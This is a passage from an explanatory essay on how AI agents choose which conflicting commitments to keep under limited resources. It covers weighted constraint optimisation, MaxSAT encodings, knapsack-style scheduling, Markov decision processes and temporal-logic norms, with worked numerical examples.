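# How AI agents should choose between commitments they cannot all keep, and what happens when their learned utilities are wrong

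## What does it mean for an agent's obligations to conflict over resources?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve some aim, usually on behalf of a person or organisation (its principal). Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that books travel. Such agents take on obligations to other parties, and meeting those obligations requires resources such as time, money, equipment and computing power. A resource is anything that one task uses up or ties up, leaving less for other tasks. An agent's obligations conflict over resources when it has enough to meet any one of them alone but not all of them together. It then has to choose which to meet.

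People have long faced conflicting obligations, and philosophers wrote about them well before computer scientists built machines that could make commitments. Both fields supply part of the vocabulary.

### Commitments and obligations

Singh (1999), *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, gives a definition of commitment that later researchers have built on. It applies to systems in which several independent agents deal with one another. Singh treats a commitment as a relation with four parts, written C(x, y, G, p). The debtor, x, owes it to the creditor, y, to make the discharge condition, p, true. The context group, G, is the organisation whose norms apply and which settles disputes. Whether p is true depends on the world and not on anybody's state of mind, so a courier who tries hard but fails to deliver a parcel has not discharged the commitment.

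Singh left time out of this definition for simplicity, which makes it awkward to apply when the agent is short of time. In *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019) put the deadline inside the condition. For example, "the package has arrived by 11am" is false at 9am but may still become true. If the package hasn't arrived by 11am, the condition is permanently false. They also make commitments conditional, so a merchant might owe the goods only once the customer has paid. If the customer has paid and the goods can no longer arrive in time, the merchant has violated the commitment, even if the delay came from keeping other commitments.

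Some commitments are ongoing. A gardener who commits to keeping a lawn green must come back whenever it turns brown, and *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) counts the commitment as kept if he restores the lawn. Such a commitment takes up some of the agent's time for as long as it lasts, and nobody can say exactly how much at the outset.

Obligation is a wider term than commitment. It covers anything the agent must do or avoid, whether the source is its own commitment, an instruction, a rule or a moral duty. In a later retrospective essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh points out that a commitment always traces back to something the debtor communicated, whereas a designer can impose an obligation by fiat. The parties can also change a commitment between themselves, for instance when the creditor releases the debtor. So an agent short of time can probably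 renegotiate its promises more easily than its rules.

### Logical conflicts and resource conflicts

Some obligations conflict logically, regardless of how many resources the agent has. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) describes a shop worker named Andy who must not disclose confidential information to employees of other companies, but must share information about a joint project with a partner firm. If the project information is confidential, he must both share it and not share it. More hours or more colleagues would not help. Somebody has to change one of the rules or decide which takes priority.

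Andy must also answer the phone immediately when a customer calls, and he must serve customers at the till between ten and eleven. He can do either, but if the phone rings while he is serving, one person cannot do both. This is a resource conflict, and hiring a second assistant would resolve it.

As a rough test, an agent's obligations conflict over resources if it could meet each one alone with what it has, but could meet them all only if it had more of something. An agent with ten hours that has promised a single twelve-hour job has promised too much, but it has no conflict between obligations.

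Agents sometimes risk resource conflicts on purpose. In an example from Singh's essay, an airline sells 120 bookings on a plane with 100 seats. It owes a seat to every ticketed passenger and could board any one of them, but not all 120. It expects some of them not to turn up. If more than 100 do, it compensates those it leaves behind, and it still gains on average from overbooking. Singh uses the case to show that having a commitment is different from having a goal, since the airline has no goal of boarding everybody. The case also shows that a resource conflict may not be certain when an agent makes its promises.

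### Where the ideas come from

The oldest of the three main sources is a book of moral philosophy, Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. He should obviously break it. On his account, he has a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress. Each is a "prima facie duty", meaning that it would settle what he ought to do if nothing else of moral importance bore on the act. Here the duty to relieve distress is more pressing, so it becomes his actual duty. The promise still counts, and he owes it to his friend to make up for the broken appointment somehow.

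Ross was arguing against philosophers who held that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone to whom the promiser has promised nothing. Ross doubts that anyone would feel obliged to break the promise for one extra unit. His opponents can reply that keeping promises has a further benefit, because it strengthens the trust everyone relies on. Ross answers that even if we count that benefit, we can imagine a case where breaking the promise would produce slightly more good, and the promise still seems to bind. As he admits, the argument rests on what people think when they reflect, so a reader who doesn't share the intuition has little reason to accept it. But if he is right, a promise matters for more than the good that keeping it produces.

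Ross offers only a rough ordering of duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he thought the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return favours generally weightier than the duty to promote the general good, and the duty not to harm people weightier than the duty to benefit them. He saw no other general rules for comparing duties. The agent has to study the situation and form a judgement, which Ross calls "highly fallible" but the only guide there is. Giving an agent's obligations numerical weights keeps Ross's idea that duties can outweigh one another, but adds a precision he thought unavailable.

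The philosopher Michael Bratman and the AI researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack considered a different kind of scarcity, an agent's limited time to think. In standard decision theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack object that real agents need time for this calculation, and that the world may change while they are doing it. They propose that an agent should mostly stick to its plans. When a new option comes up, a quick filter checks whether it is compatible with what the agent already intends. The agent ignores incompatible options without weighing them, unless one triggers an override that the designer has set for serious problems and opportunities.

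Bratman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of setting the override with an imaginary robot sent to replace the picture tube in a faulty display. When it arrives, it discovers that it could repair the old tube instead. It stops to weigh the two options and concludes that repair is slightly better, but it would have done better overall to fit the new tube and move on to its next job. A less sensitive override would make the robot waste less time on such questions, but also miss some changes of plan that were worth making. Bratman and colleagues hold that no design can avoid both mistakes every time. For an agent with too many commitments, deciding which ones to keep also uses up time it needs to carry them out.

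In an example from the same paper, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to buy a book with cash. It need not be inconsistent with a plan simply to buy the book, because a credit card would do. Some resource conflicts therefore disappear when the agent finds another way to do what it promised. It has to break a commitment only when no available means would let it keep them all.

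Singh added the social side, treating what an agent owes as a public fact between two parties and not just a matter of its private plans. He mentions Ross's duties as capturing similar intuitions. At the end of the 1999 paper, he remarks that conflicts may require modelling the "strength" of a commitment, but he doesn't develop the idea. Twenty years later, Telang and colleagues gave an example that comes close to a resource conflict. Two agents each commit to paying a third agent a dollar if it gives them its only slice of cake. The owner can satisfy only one of them, and how it should decide is outside the article's scope. The owner has not yet promised anything to anybody, but if it had promised the slice to both, its own obligations would conflict. This work can tell a designer exactly what an agent owes and when it has failed to deliver, but not which commitment the agent should break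 when it can't keep them all.

### Weights, utilities and regret

To choose between failures, an agent needs a way to compare them. Designers usually begin by sorting the conditions on a plan into hard constraints, which every acceptable plan must satisfy, and soft constraints, which a plan may violate for a stated penalty. If the agent has ten hours, that limit is a hard constraint, because no plan can use an eleventh. Its commitments are often soft constraints, so a plan that breaks one can still be acceptable, but it is worse than the same plan with the commitment kept.

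An obligation's weight is a number that measures how much keeping it matters compared with keeping the others. Weights are the simplest form of a utility function, which is a rule that assigns every outcome a number for the agent to maximize. With weights alone, an outcome's number is the sum of the weights of the obligations the agent kept.

Suppose a program tells Andy what to do when the phone rings while he is serving a customer at the till. If the shop's owner writes down the numbers herself, say 5 for answering the call and 3 for continuing to serve, the program uses a specified utility, meaning that people fixed the utility function before the agent acts. If the program instead estimates the numbers from data, perhaps from the shop's record of complaints, it uses a learned utility.

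Now suppose that customers whom Andy leaves standing at the till complain, while callers who get no answer just ring another shop. From the complaints, the program might learn a weight of 3 for the till and only 2 for the phone, when answering the phone is truly worth 5. This gap between the utility the program uses and the one it should serve is called misspecification. Another year of complaints would not close it, because those callers still would not complain. The program therefore keeps Andy at the till, which is truly worth 3, when he could have answered the phone. The regret is the true value of the best available choice minus the true value of the choice made, which here is 5 − 3 = 2.

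### Four commitments and ten hours

We will use one small example to compare methods. An agent has 10 hours and has made four commitments, all due at the end of that time.

| Commitment | Hours needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 4 |

The agent must finish a commitment for it to count, so four hours of work on A are worth nothing. It can work on only one commitment at a time and cannot get more hours or pass work to anyone else. Each commitment fits into the agent's 10 hours by itself, but together they need 7 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 20 hours.

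Four pairs fit:

- A and D, which take 10 hours
- B and C, which take 10 hours
- B and D, which take 8 hours
- C and D, which take 8 hours

The agent cannot keep A together with B or C, because either pair needs 12 hours. It cannot keep any three commitments, because even the three shortest, B, C and D, need 13 hours. It must therefore break at least two of its four commitments.

The agent can keep any two of B, C and D, but not all three. Joyce represents conflicts as a graph, with a point for each rule and a line between any two rules that clash, and looks for sets of rules with no lines between them. This works for Andy, whose duties clash in pairs. Here the only lines would run from A to B and from A to C, so the method would find no conflict among B, C and D, although the agent is three hours short. An agent whose commitments share a budget has to check whether the total they require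 fits within it.

This example raises two questions. Given these weights, which commitments should the agent keep, and how should it work that out? And what should it do if the weights are wrong?

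## How does weighted constraint optimisation choose which commitments to keep?

Weighted constraint optimisation is the simplest numerical way to choose between commitments. The agent considers every set of commitments it has the resources to keep, adds up the weights in each set, and picks the set with the largest total.

To write this as a formula, let xᵢ be 1 if the agent keeps commitment i and 0 if it breaks it. Let wᵢ be the commitment's weight, hᵢ the hours it needs, and H the hours the agent has. The agent then chooses the x values that

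make Σ wᵢxᵢ as large as possible, provided that Σ hᵢxᵢ ≤ H.

A set of commitments that meets this hard constraint on hours is called feasible.

The example with ten hours and four commitments has 16 possible sets, counting the empty one, and nine are feasible. Only the four feasible pairs matter, since an agent that keeps any one commitment always has time for a second.

| Commitments kept | Hours used | Weight kept | Weight broken |
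|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| A and D | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| B and D | 8 | 12 | 17 |
| C and D | 8 | 11 | 18 |

The agent should keep B and C and break A, even though A has the largest weight, because A takes seven hours and leaves room only for D. An agent that worked down the list from its most important commitment would keep A and D and end up one point worse off.

The last two columns always add up to 29, the total weight of the four commitments, so the agent gets the same result whether it looks for the set that keeps the most weight or the set that breaks the least. If the agent didn't know the weights and planned for the worst case, the total would differ from case to case, and the two rules could select different sets.

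The two best plans differ by one point, which is enough to decide between them under the formula. Ross's doubt that a single extra unit of good could justify breaking a promise gives the agent no reason to prefer A and D. He was comparing a promise with a benefit that nobody had promised, whereas here every plan breaks at least two promises.

### Writing the choice as clauses

Designers usually translate a problem of this kind into a standard form and give it to an existing solver, rather than write a new program. One such form is weighted partial MaxSAT, which is built from clauses. A clause is a list of true-or-false statements joined by "or", so it holds if at least one of them is true. Some clauses are hard and must hold. The others are soft, and each has a weight. The solver looks for a way to assign true or false to each statement that satisfies every hard clause and minimises the total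 weight of unsatisfied soft clauses.

Let the letter A stand for the statement "the agent keeps A", and likewise for the others. The example needs three hard clauses:

- not A, or not B
- not A, or not C
- not B, or not C, or not D

It also needs four soft clauses: A with weight 10, B with weight 8, C with weight 7 and D with weight 4.

The hard clauses enforce the ten-hour limit, because any set that takes more than ten hours contains A and B, or A and C, or all of B, C and D. The third clause records the conflict among B, C and D, which Joyce's graph of pairs would miss. With many commitments there can be a huge number of conflicting groups, so designers usually encode the sum of the hours directly.

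Clauses can also represent commitments whose importance depends on one another, which a plain sum of weights cannot. Suppose the agent has promised A and D to the same customer, who would tolerate one broken promise but leave after two, and that losing the customer adds 3 to the loss. The designer adds a soft clause, "A or D", with weight 3. Keeping B and C now loses 10 + 4 + 3 = 17, while keeping A and D still loses 15, so the agent should switch to A and D. Without this clause, the solver would have returned B and C, and its output would not have shown the mistake.

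### What an hour is worth

We can estimate how much an extra hour would be worth to the agent by supposing that it can keep a commitment in part, so that half the work on A earns half its weight. The agent should then start with whatever earns the most per hour. B earns 8/5 = 1.6 per hour, A earns 10/7 ≈ 1.43, C earns 1.4 and D earns 1.33. The agent spends five hours on B and the other five on A, finishing five sevenths of it, for a total of 8 + 50/7 ≈ 15.14.

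The real agent gains nothing from doing part of A, but 15.14 is still an upper bound on what any real plan can be worth, because allowing partial work only adds options. The weights are whole numbers, so no real plan can be worth more than 15. B and C together are worth 15, which proves they are the best choice without checking the other sets.

In the pretend version, an extra hour would go to A and add 10/7 to the total value. Economists call this a shadow price. The agent can decide quickly by multiplying the hours each commitment needs by 10/7 and keeping those worth more than the result. For B the result is 7.14 and the commitment is worth 8, so the agent keeps it. For A both figures are 10, so the comparison is a tie. The results for C and D are 7.14 and 4.29, but they are worth only 7 and 4, so the agent would break both.

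This gives the wrong answer for C, and changing the price doesn't help. C is worth keeping only if the price is at most 1.4 per hour, but A is worth breaking only if it is at least 1.43, so no price leads the agent to choose B and C. The problem is that the agent can't keep part of a commitment. C is worth slightly less per hour than A, but it exactly fills the five hours that B leaves over.

The true value of an extra hour also depends on how many hours the agent already has. With nine hours, the agent's best choice is B and D, worth 12 in total. A tenth hour raises the best total to 15, so it is worth 3. An eleventh would be worth nothing, because no better set fits. A twelfth would let the agent keep A and B for 18, adding 3 again. An agent that paid 1.43 for an eleventh hour would therefore waste its money unless it could also buy a twelfth.

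The price is more reliable for ruling commitments out. At this price, the time D needs is worth 0.29 more than D's weight, so any plan that includes D is worth at most 15.14 − 0.29 = 14.85. Since the agent already has a plan worth 15, it can rule out D. It could refuse a new two-hour job with a weight of 2 on the same grounds, without recomputing its schedule.

### Finding the best set among many

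Checking 16 sets is easy, but each extra commitment doubles the number of sets. Twenty commitments give about a million, and fifty give more than a thousand trillion. Computer scientists call the version with a single budget the knapsack problem. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every problem of this kind, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

A simple rule of thumb is to take commitments in order of weight per hour and skip any that no longer fit. This works in the example, where the agent takes B, skips A, and takes C. But if it had only seven hours, it would take B, leave two hours unused, and finish with a total weight of 8, when A alone would have given it 10.

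When the only budget is time, measured in whole hours, the agent can find the exact answer by building a table. It takes the commitments one at a time and records the most weight it could keep with each number of hours from 0 to 10. After A and B, it considers C. With ten hours, it could leave C out and keep A, for a weight of 10, or it could do C and use the other five hours for B, for 7 + 8 = 15. It records 15. Doing D would leave seven hours, and the best use of those is A, for 4 + 10 = 14. That is less than 15, so the agent leaves D out. With fifty commitments and 1,000 hours, the table has about 50,000 entries. It grows quickly with several budgets, because the agent needs an entry for every combination of hours, money and equipment.

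General solvers split the problem into cases and use bounds to avoid exploring most of them. If the agent keeps A, only D can join it, for a total of 14. If it breaks A, it can keep B and C for a total of 15. No other plan without A can beat that, because B and C fill all ten hours and earn the most per hour of the remaining commitments. The agent should therefore keep B and C. Many MaxSAT solvers instead look for small groups of soft clauses that cannot all hold. A and B clash, so every plan must lose at least 8. The solver combines such facts until the loss it has proved unavoidable equals the loss of a plan it has found, which here is 14. These methods often solve large problems quickly, but some problems still take too long. An agent with little time may have to accept the best plan found so far, along with a bound on how much better another plan could be.

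### Two providers and a new request

The example so far has one worker and one deadline, but real providers often serve several customers at once, and their spare capacity changes over time. In *Commitment Management Through Constraint Reification* (2004), Chalmers, Preece and colleagues built a program to handle this situation in virtual organisations, which are groups of independent providers that pool their resources to sell a service together.

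In their example, one provider can supply 12 units of a resource at any moment and the other can supply 10. They have three commitments:

- c1: 5 units from time 0 to 5, from the first provider
- c2: 3 units from time 6 to 10, from the first provider
- c3: 5 units from time 0 to 7, from the second provider

A customer now asks for 15 units from time 0 to 10 (request N in the paper). The providers can supply 22 units in total, so accepting N would leave 7 for everything else.

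To accept N, the providers must break either c3 or both c1 and c2. Breaking only c1 frees 5 units at the start, which is enough from time 0 to 5 because c3 needs only 5 of the 7 remaining units. But between times 6 and 7, c2 needs 3 units and c3 needs 5, for a total of 8, so the providers are one unit short for that hour. Breaking only c2 doesn't work either, because c1 and c3 together need 10 units at the start.

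The program finds these options using constraint reification, which attaches a true-or-false marker to each constraint. Chalmers and colleagues introduce it with a number D between 1 and 9 and two constraints, that D is at most 5 and that D is more than 5. No number satisfies both, so a solver without markers would report only that there is no solution, while one with markers can report that numbers from 1 to 5 satisfy the first constraint and numbers from 6 to 9 satisfy the second. If the designer sets the second marker to "true" in advance, that constraint changes from soft to hard, and the solver has to choose a number from 6 to 9.

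For commitments, the program first puts a marker on every hour. The marker is 1 if the customer gets the full amount in that hour and 0 otherwise. It then adds up the hourly markers and counts the commitment as kept only if the sum equals its length, which is 5 for c1, 4 for c2 and 7 for c3. The program lists four main options:

- reject N and keep all three commitments
- accept N and break c1 and c2
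- accept N and break c3
- accept N and break c1 and c3

Breaking c3 is enough by itself, but the last option is what happens if the providers try to break only c1. They serve c3 in full for six hours and fall one unit short in the seventh, so the program gives c3 the markers 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and records it as broken. It would also record c3 as broken if the customer got nothing, though a customer might see a large difference between the two.

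The program uses preference strategies to decide which options to look for. It can favour the new request and break any commitments that conflict with it, favour existing commitments and break as few as possible, or favour the commitments of a particular provider. These strategies don't measure how much each commitment matters. For example, if the providers break as few commitments as possible, they will break one very valuable commitment to save two trivial ones.

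In their discussion, Chalmers and colleagues add a way to score the options the program has found. Each option's score is the revenue from the commitments kept, including N if the providers accept it, minus a penalty for each existing commitment broken. They assume revenues of 5 for c1, 12 for c2, 7 for c3 and 15 for N, and a penalty of 5 per broken commitment.

| Option | Revenue | Penalties | Score |
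|---|---|---|---|
| Reject N | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Accept N, break c1 and c2 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Accept N, break c3 | 32 | 5 | 27 |

The providers should accept N and break c3, because c3 has a weight of 12 and N has a weight of 15. An existing commitment's weight is the revenue lost by breaking it plus the penalty, which comes to 10 for c1, 17 for c2 and 12 for c3. N's weight includes no penalty because the providers haven't promised it yet. If the penalty for breaking c3 were more than 8, its weight would exceed 15 and the providers should turn N down, so a penalty can protect existing customers from being dropped for a slightly better offer.

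The providers can also use the scores to work out what the missing unit is worth. With one more unit between times 6 and 7, they could break only c1 and score 12 + 7 + 15 − 5 = 29, which is 2 better than before. Chalmers and colleagues point out that a member of the group may have held back some capacity for other business, and that the list of options can guide a negotiation over it. So it makes sense to compute the options before deciding to break anything.

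### Attaching the numbers to the commitments

The 2004 program used scores only after the search. *A Semantic Web Approach to Handling Soft Constraints in Virtual Organisations* (Preece, Chalmers and colleagues, 2006) returned to the same two providers and gave each constraint a utility between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for constraints that matter more. It records the utility separately from the constraint because the utility measures importance relative to the other constraints in a particular problem. An agent therefore can't simply merge two lists of commitments, since a commitment rated 0.8 on one list may matter less than one rated 0.5 on the other. *A Reusable Commitment Management Service using Semantic Web Technology* (Preece, Chalmers and McKenzie) used the same representation in two demonstrations, one for multimedia services and one for disaster response.

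The 2006 work also surveys other ways to put numbers on constraints. In a weighted constraint satisfaction problem, each combination of values can have its own penalty, so a constraint can be broken to different degrees. A delivery might have no penalty if it arrives by 11am, a penalty of 2 if it arrives by noon and a penalty of 10 if it comes later. The solver then looks for the lowest total penalty. This would let the two providers treat one short hour as a small failure. MaxSAT is the special case in which every variable is true or false and each soft clause has a single penalty.

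Fuzzy constraint problems instead rate each combination from 0 to 1, and solvers usually judge a solution by its worst rating. A similar rule for the four commitments would judge each plan by the heaviest commitment it breaks. Keeping B and C breaks A, which has weight 10. Keeping A and D breaks nothing heavier than B, which has weight 8, so this rule would choose A and D. The weights are the same under both rules, so adding them up is a separate decision, which lets several moderate commitments outweigh a large one. Designers who want to prevent that for some obligations can give those obligations strict priority.

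### Scoring whole plans

The methods above choose a set of commitments, but the actions an agent takes to reach its goals may also break rules. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) scores entire plans. A plan's utility is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total penalty for its rule violations, with repeated violations of the same rule each counted. Shams and colleagues treat rules as soft constraints because they think an agent may do better to break a rule that would stop it from achieving an important goal or following a more important rule.

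Their example is an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. One rule forbids starting to build a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks, and breaking it costs 5. Another requires the agent to stop distributing water within two time units of detecting poison, and breaking it costs 10. The program finds three plans:

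- run only the hospital, for 25
- run the hospital and the camp but break the shelter rule twice, for 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33
- run both without breaking any rule, for 43

The agent chooses the third plan, so the example doesn't show that breaking a rule can be the best choice. If that plan were unavailable, the agent would break the shelter rule twice, because the camp's value of 18 exceeds the total penalty of 10. If the penalty were more than 9 per violation, it would instead run only the hospital.

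The solver finds the best plan for the numbers it is given, but the scoring is flawed because it ties the penalty to detecting a shock rather than to the danger. The agent has 13 time units to detect a shock (1 unit), evacuate the area (5), secure it (3) and build the shelter (4), in that order. These steps take all 13 units, so building always starts eight units after the first detection, long after the ban on building has expired. A plan can break the shelter rule only if the agent checks for shocks again shortly before it starts to build, so the best plan must leave those checks out. The rule presumably exists to keep people from building while the ground is shaking, but the agent gets the highest score by not checking whether it is.

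Shams and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. They prove that it finds every valid plan up to a chosen length and nothing else, but the user has to find a suitable length by experiment.

### When the agent is unsure of the facts

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, consider an agent that, unlike those discussed so far, may not know which of its obligations apply. Each rule has a positive whole number as its weight, and the agent chooses the decision whose violated rules have the lowest total weight. They calculate an objective total from the actual facts and a subjective total from the agent's beliefs, assuming the worst about anything those beliefs leave open.

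They illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that knows an emergency vehicle is coming up behind it. One rule, with a weight of 1, requires the car to move right. Another, with a weight of 2, forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there. The car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist.

| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
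| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Staying is certain to incur a penalty of 1, while moving might incur a penalty of 2. Given its beliefs, the car should stay. If there is a cyclist, staying is also the best choice given the facts. If there isn't, the car should have moved, and its regret is 1.

The worst-case rule ignores how likely it is that a cyclist is there. If the chance were 10%, moving would have an expected penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, compared with a certain penalty of 1 for staying, so an agent that minimised expected penalty would move. With these weights, it would stay only if the chance were above one half. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the possibilities need not be equally likely. That is a good reason not to assume equal chances, but it doesn't rule out using a reasonable estimate from the car's sensors. A weight of 2 also seems far too low for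 the risk of hitting a cyclist. With a weight of 100, minimising expected penalty would keep the car in its lane too, unless the chance were below 1%. Some of the appeal of worst-case reasoning here may therefore come from a weight that understates the harm.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two totals agree for every decision under certain conditions, mainly that the problem is local and truthful. In a local problem, the agent's beliefs determine whether each rule is in force and whether a decision would break it. In a truthful problem, the agent's beliefs about matters outside its control are all true, though it may have no belief about some of those matters.

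Rewriting the rules makes the car's problem local. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist. It must not move right if it can't rule out a cyclist. Both rules now have a weight of 1, and they never apply at the same time. Whatever the facts are, a car that is unsure about the cyclist breaks no rule by staying and breaks one by moving, so the two totals agree.

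But if there is no cyclist, the car still blocks the emergency vehicle, and the new rules just stop counting this as a violation. A car that never checked for cyclists could never rule one out, so it would never have to move over. Rules about beliefs are easier for an agent to follow, but they need a further rule about what the agent must try to find out.

The same method can handle obligations that arise when an agent breaks another one, such as Ross's duty to make up for a missed appointment. If missing the appointment has a weight of 5 and failing to make up for it has a weight of 2, an agent that does both loses 7, so it still has a reason to make amends after missing the appointment.

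For local problems, Engesser and Ciabattoni show how to translate the decision into weighted partial MaxSAT. Each rule gets a new true-or-false variable that means "the agent violates this rule". Hard clauses make the variable true exactly when the decision would violate the rule according to the agent's beliefs. A soft clause with the rule's weight is satisfied when the variable is false. The translation is quick, but the resulting problem may still be hard to solve. They haven't yet implemented the translation or tested how well it scales to large sets of rules.

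The car in the example also decides only once, with its beliefs fixed. A human driver might slow down and look over their shoulder before moving, but the car can only move or stay.

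## How does the choice change when the agent acts over time?

Most agents make many decisions, and each one uses up resources that later ones may need. The choice that is best now can therefore leave an agent worse off overall. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (Zilberstein and Chien, 2026) gives an example with two agents. Neither can recharge its battery, and doing one task empties it. The first task is worth 2 if the stronger agent does it and 1 if the weaker one does. A second task appears later, worth 3 if the stronger agent does it and 1 if the weaker one does.

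| Who does the first task | First task | Second task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weaker agent | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the agents take the best option for each task as it arrives, they send the stronger agent first and earn 3, but they would earn 4 by holding it back.

The agents may not know whether a second task will come. If it comes with probability q, sending the stronger agent first earns 2 + q on average and holding it back earns 1 + 3q, so they should hold it back only if q is more than one half. An agent therefore needs some idea of what others will ask of it later to use a resource well now.

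An agent that plans ahead also risks having a task withdrawn before it can do it. In another of Zilberstein and Chien's examples, a single agent chooses between a task worth 1 that it can do immediately and a task worth 2 that it must do tomorrow. It chooses the second, the customer withdraws the request overnight, and the agent earns nothing. Waiting makes sense only if the chance that the request will still stand tomorrow is greater than 50%.

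Zilberstein and Chien's satellites have no forecast of future requests, so they react to each change as it comes. In simulations, they did nearly as well as a schedule made with knowledge of every future request. But Zilberstein and Chien also report that satellites can usually satisfy nearly all requests. Reacting without a forecast would probably fall further short of such a schedule if the agents were badly overcommitted.

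### Planning for what might happen

The standard model for decisions over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- the states the world can be in
- the actions available in each state
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- the reward for taking each action in each state

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If something from the past still matters, such as how many hours are left, the designer has to include it in the state.

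A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might reach. The agent can find the best policy by working backwards from the end. The value V(s) of a state s is the most the agent can expect to earn from there on:

V(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R is the reward, P is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

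The earlier example of the agent with ten hours and four commitments can show what a policy adds. Suppose B takes five hours with probability 0.8 and seven with probability 0.2, and the agent can find out which only by working on it. If B takes five hours, the best use of the remaining five is C, worth 7. If B takes seven, only D, worth 4, fits in the remaining three.

| Plan | Expected weight kept |
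|---|---|
| A, then D | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| B, then C regardless | 8 + 0.8 × 7 = 13.6 |
| B, then C if there is time and D if not | 8 + 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 14.4 |

An agent that had to fix its list of commitments in advance should choose A and D, but one that can adapt should start with B. It should wait to decide whether to break C or D, because it will know more in five hours.

Working backwards is easy with a few states. Zilberstein and Chien's problem has hundreds of satellites and millions of variables, so the satellites revise their schedules as they go. A satellite may miss observations while it computes a new schedule. Suppose the current schedule would satisfy 50 requests, pausing to replan would lose 4 of them, and the new schedule would satisfy 52 even after the pause. The new schedule satisfies 6 more requests than the old one would after the same pause. Subtracting the 4 lost to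 the pause leaves a net gain of 2.

This is a numerical version of the problem faced by Bratman's robot, which wasted time weighing two ways to fix a display. But a satellite has to compute the new schedule to find out that it would satisfy 52 requests. Zilberstein and Chien have each satellite assume that a new schedule would satisfy every request in its neighbourhood, so satellites are more likely to replan too often than too rarely.

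### Rules about whole histories

In a Markov decision process, each reward is for a single step, but many obligations last for many steps, like the gardener's commitment to keep a lawn green. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) therefore writes each norm as a condition on the agent's whole history. It uses linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A robot's duty to clean becomes "at every step from now on, all the rooms are clean".

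Choosing the policy with the highest probability of obeying every norm doesn't work for a robot vacuum cleaner used as a test case. A person in the house makes a mess with probability 0.2 at each step, so the rooms are certain to be dirty at some point. Every policy therefore has probability zero of obeying the norm forever, and a robot that cleans all day scores the same as one that never moves.

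Kasenberg and Scheutz solve this by letting the robot suspend a norm for one step at a cost equal to the norm's weight. The robot then looks for the policy with the lowest expected value of

Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ is 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before. This keeps the total penalty finite even if the robot never obeys a norm again. If the robot permanently suspends a norm with a weight of 1, the total penalty is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

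The robot has up to four norms. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and keeping people from injury 40,000. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested it in four simulated situations:

- With only the cleaning norm, the robot cleans for as long as it can and then stops to recharge, because a dead battery would end its cleaning for good.
- If it finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps, it waits. This costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for vacuuming it up.
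- If it finds broken glass and can't warn anybody, it vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage, at a cost of 200. The person enters the room with probability 0.125 at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step would cost 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001.
- If it can warn the person, who may be on the phone, it does so and leaves the glass where it is forever. The expected cost is 3.96 for the interruption plus 100 for the dirty room, which is still less than 200.

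In the last case, the choice depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, leaving the glass forever would carry a penalty of 200 for the dirty room alone. The possible interruption would push the total above the penalty for vacuuming, so the robot would clean up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that discounting future wrongs is debatable. But without discounting, breaking even a trivial norm forever would carry an infinite penalty.

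The wording of the cleaning norm causes another problem because it requires all the rooms to be clean. Once the robot decides to leave the glass, the norm is broken at every step. Further messes don't make the violation any worse, so the robot would have no reason to clean anything else. This problem doesn't show up in the fourth test because the person makes no new messes in it.

The method also slows down as norms are added. At each step the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each norm, which gives 16 combinations for four norms and more than a million for twenty. The method needs the weights and probabilities in advance.

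### Limits on how often an obligation gives way

With weights alone, a principal can't easily tell how often the agent will break each obligation. A constrained Markov decision process lets the principal set a limit directly. The agent chooses a policy that

makes E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)] as large as possible, provided that E[Σ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, C counts violations, and d is the limit.

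A common way to solve this is to turn the limit into a penalty. The agent maximises

E[Σ R] − λ(E[Σ C] − d)

where λ is a multiplier that starts at zero or some small value. After each round, the algorithm adjusts it:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η(E[Σ C] − d)

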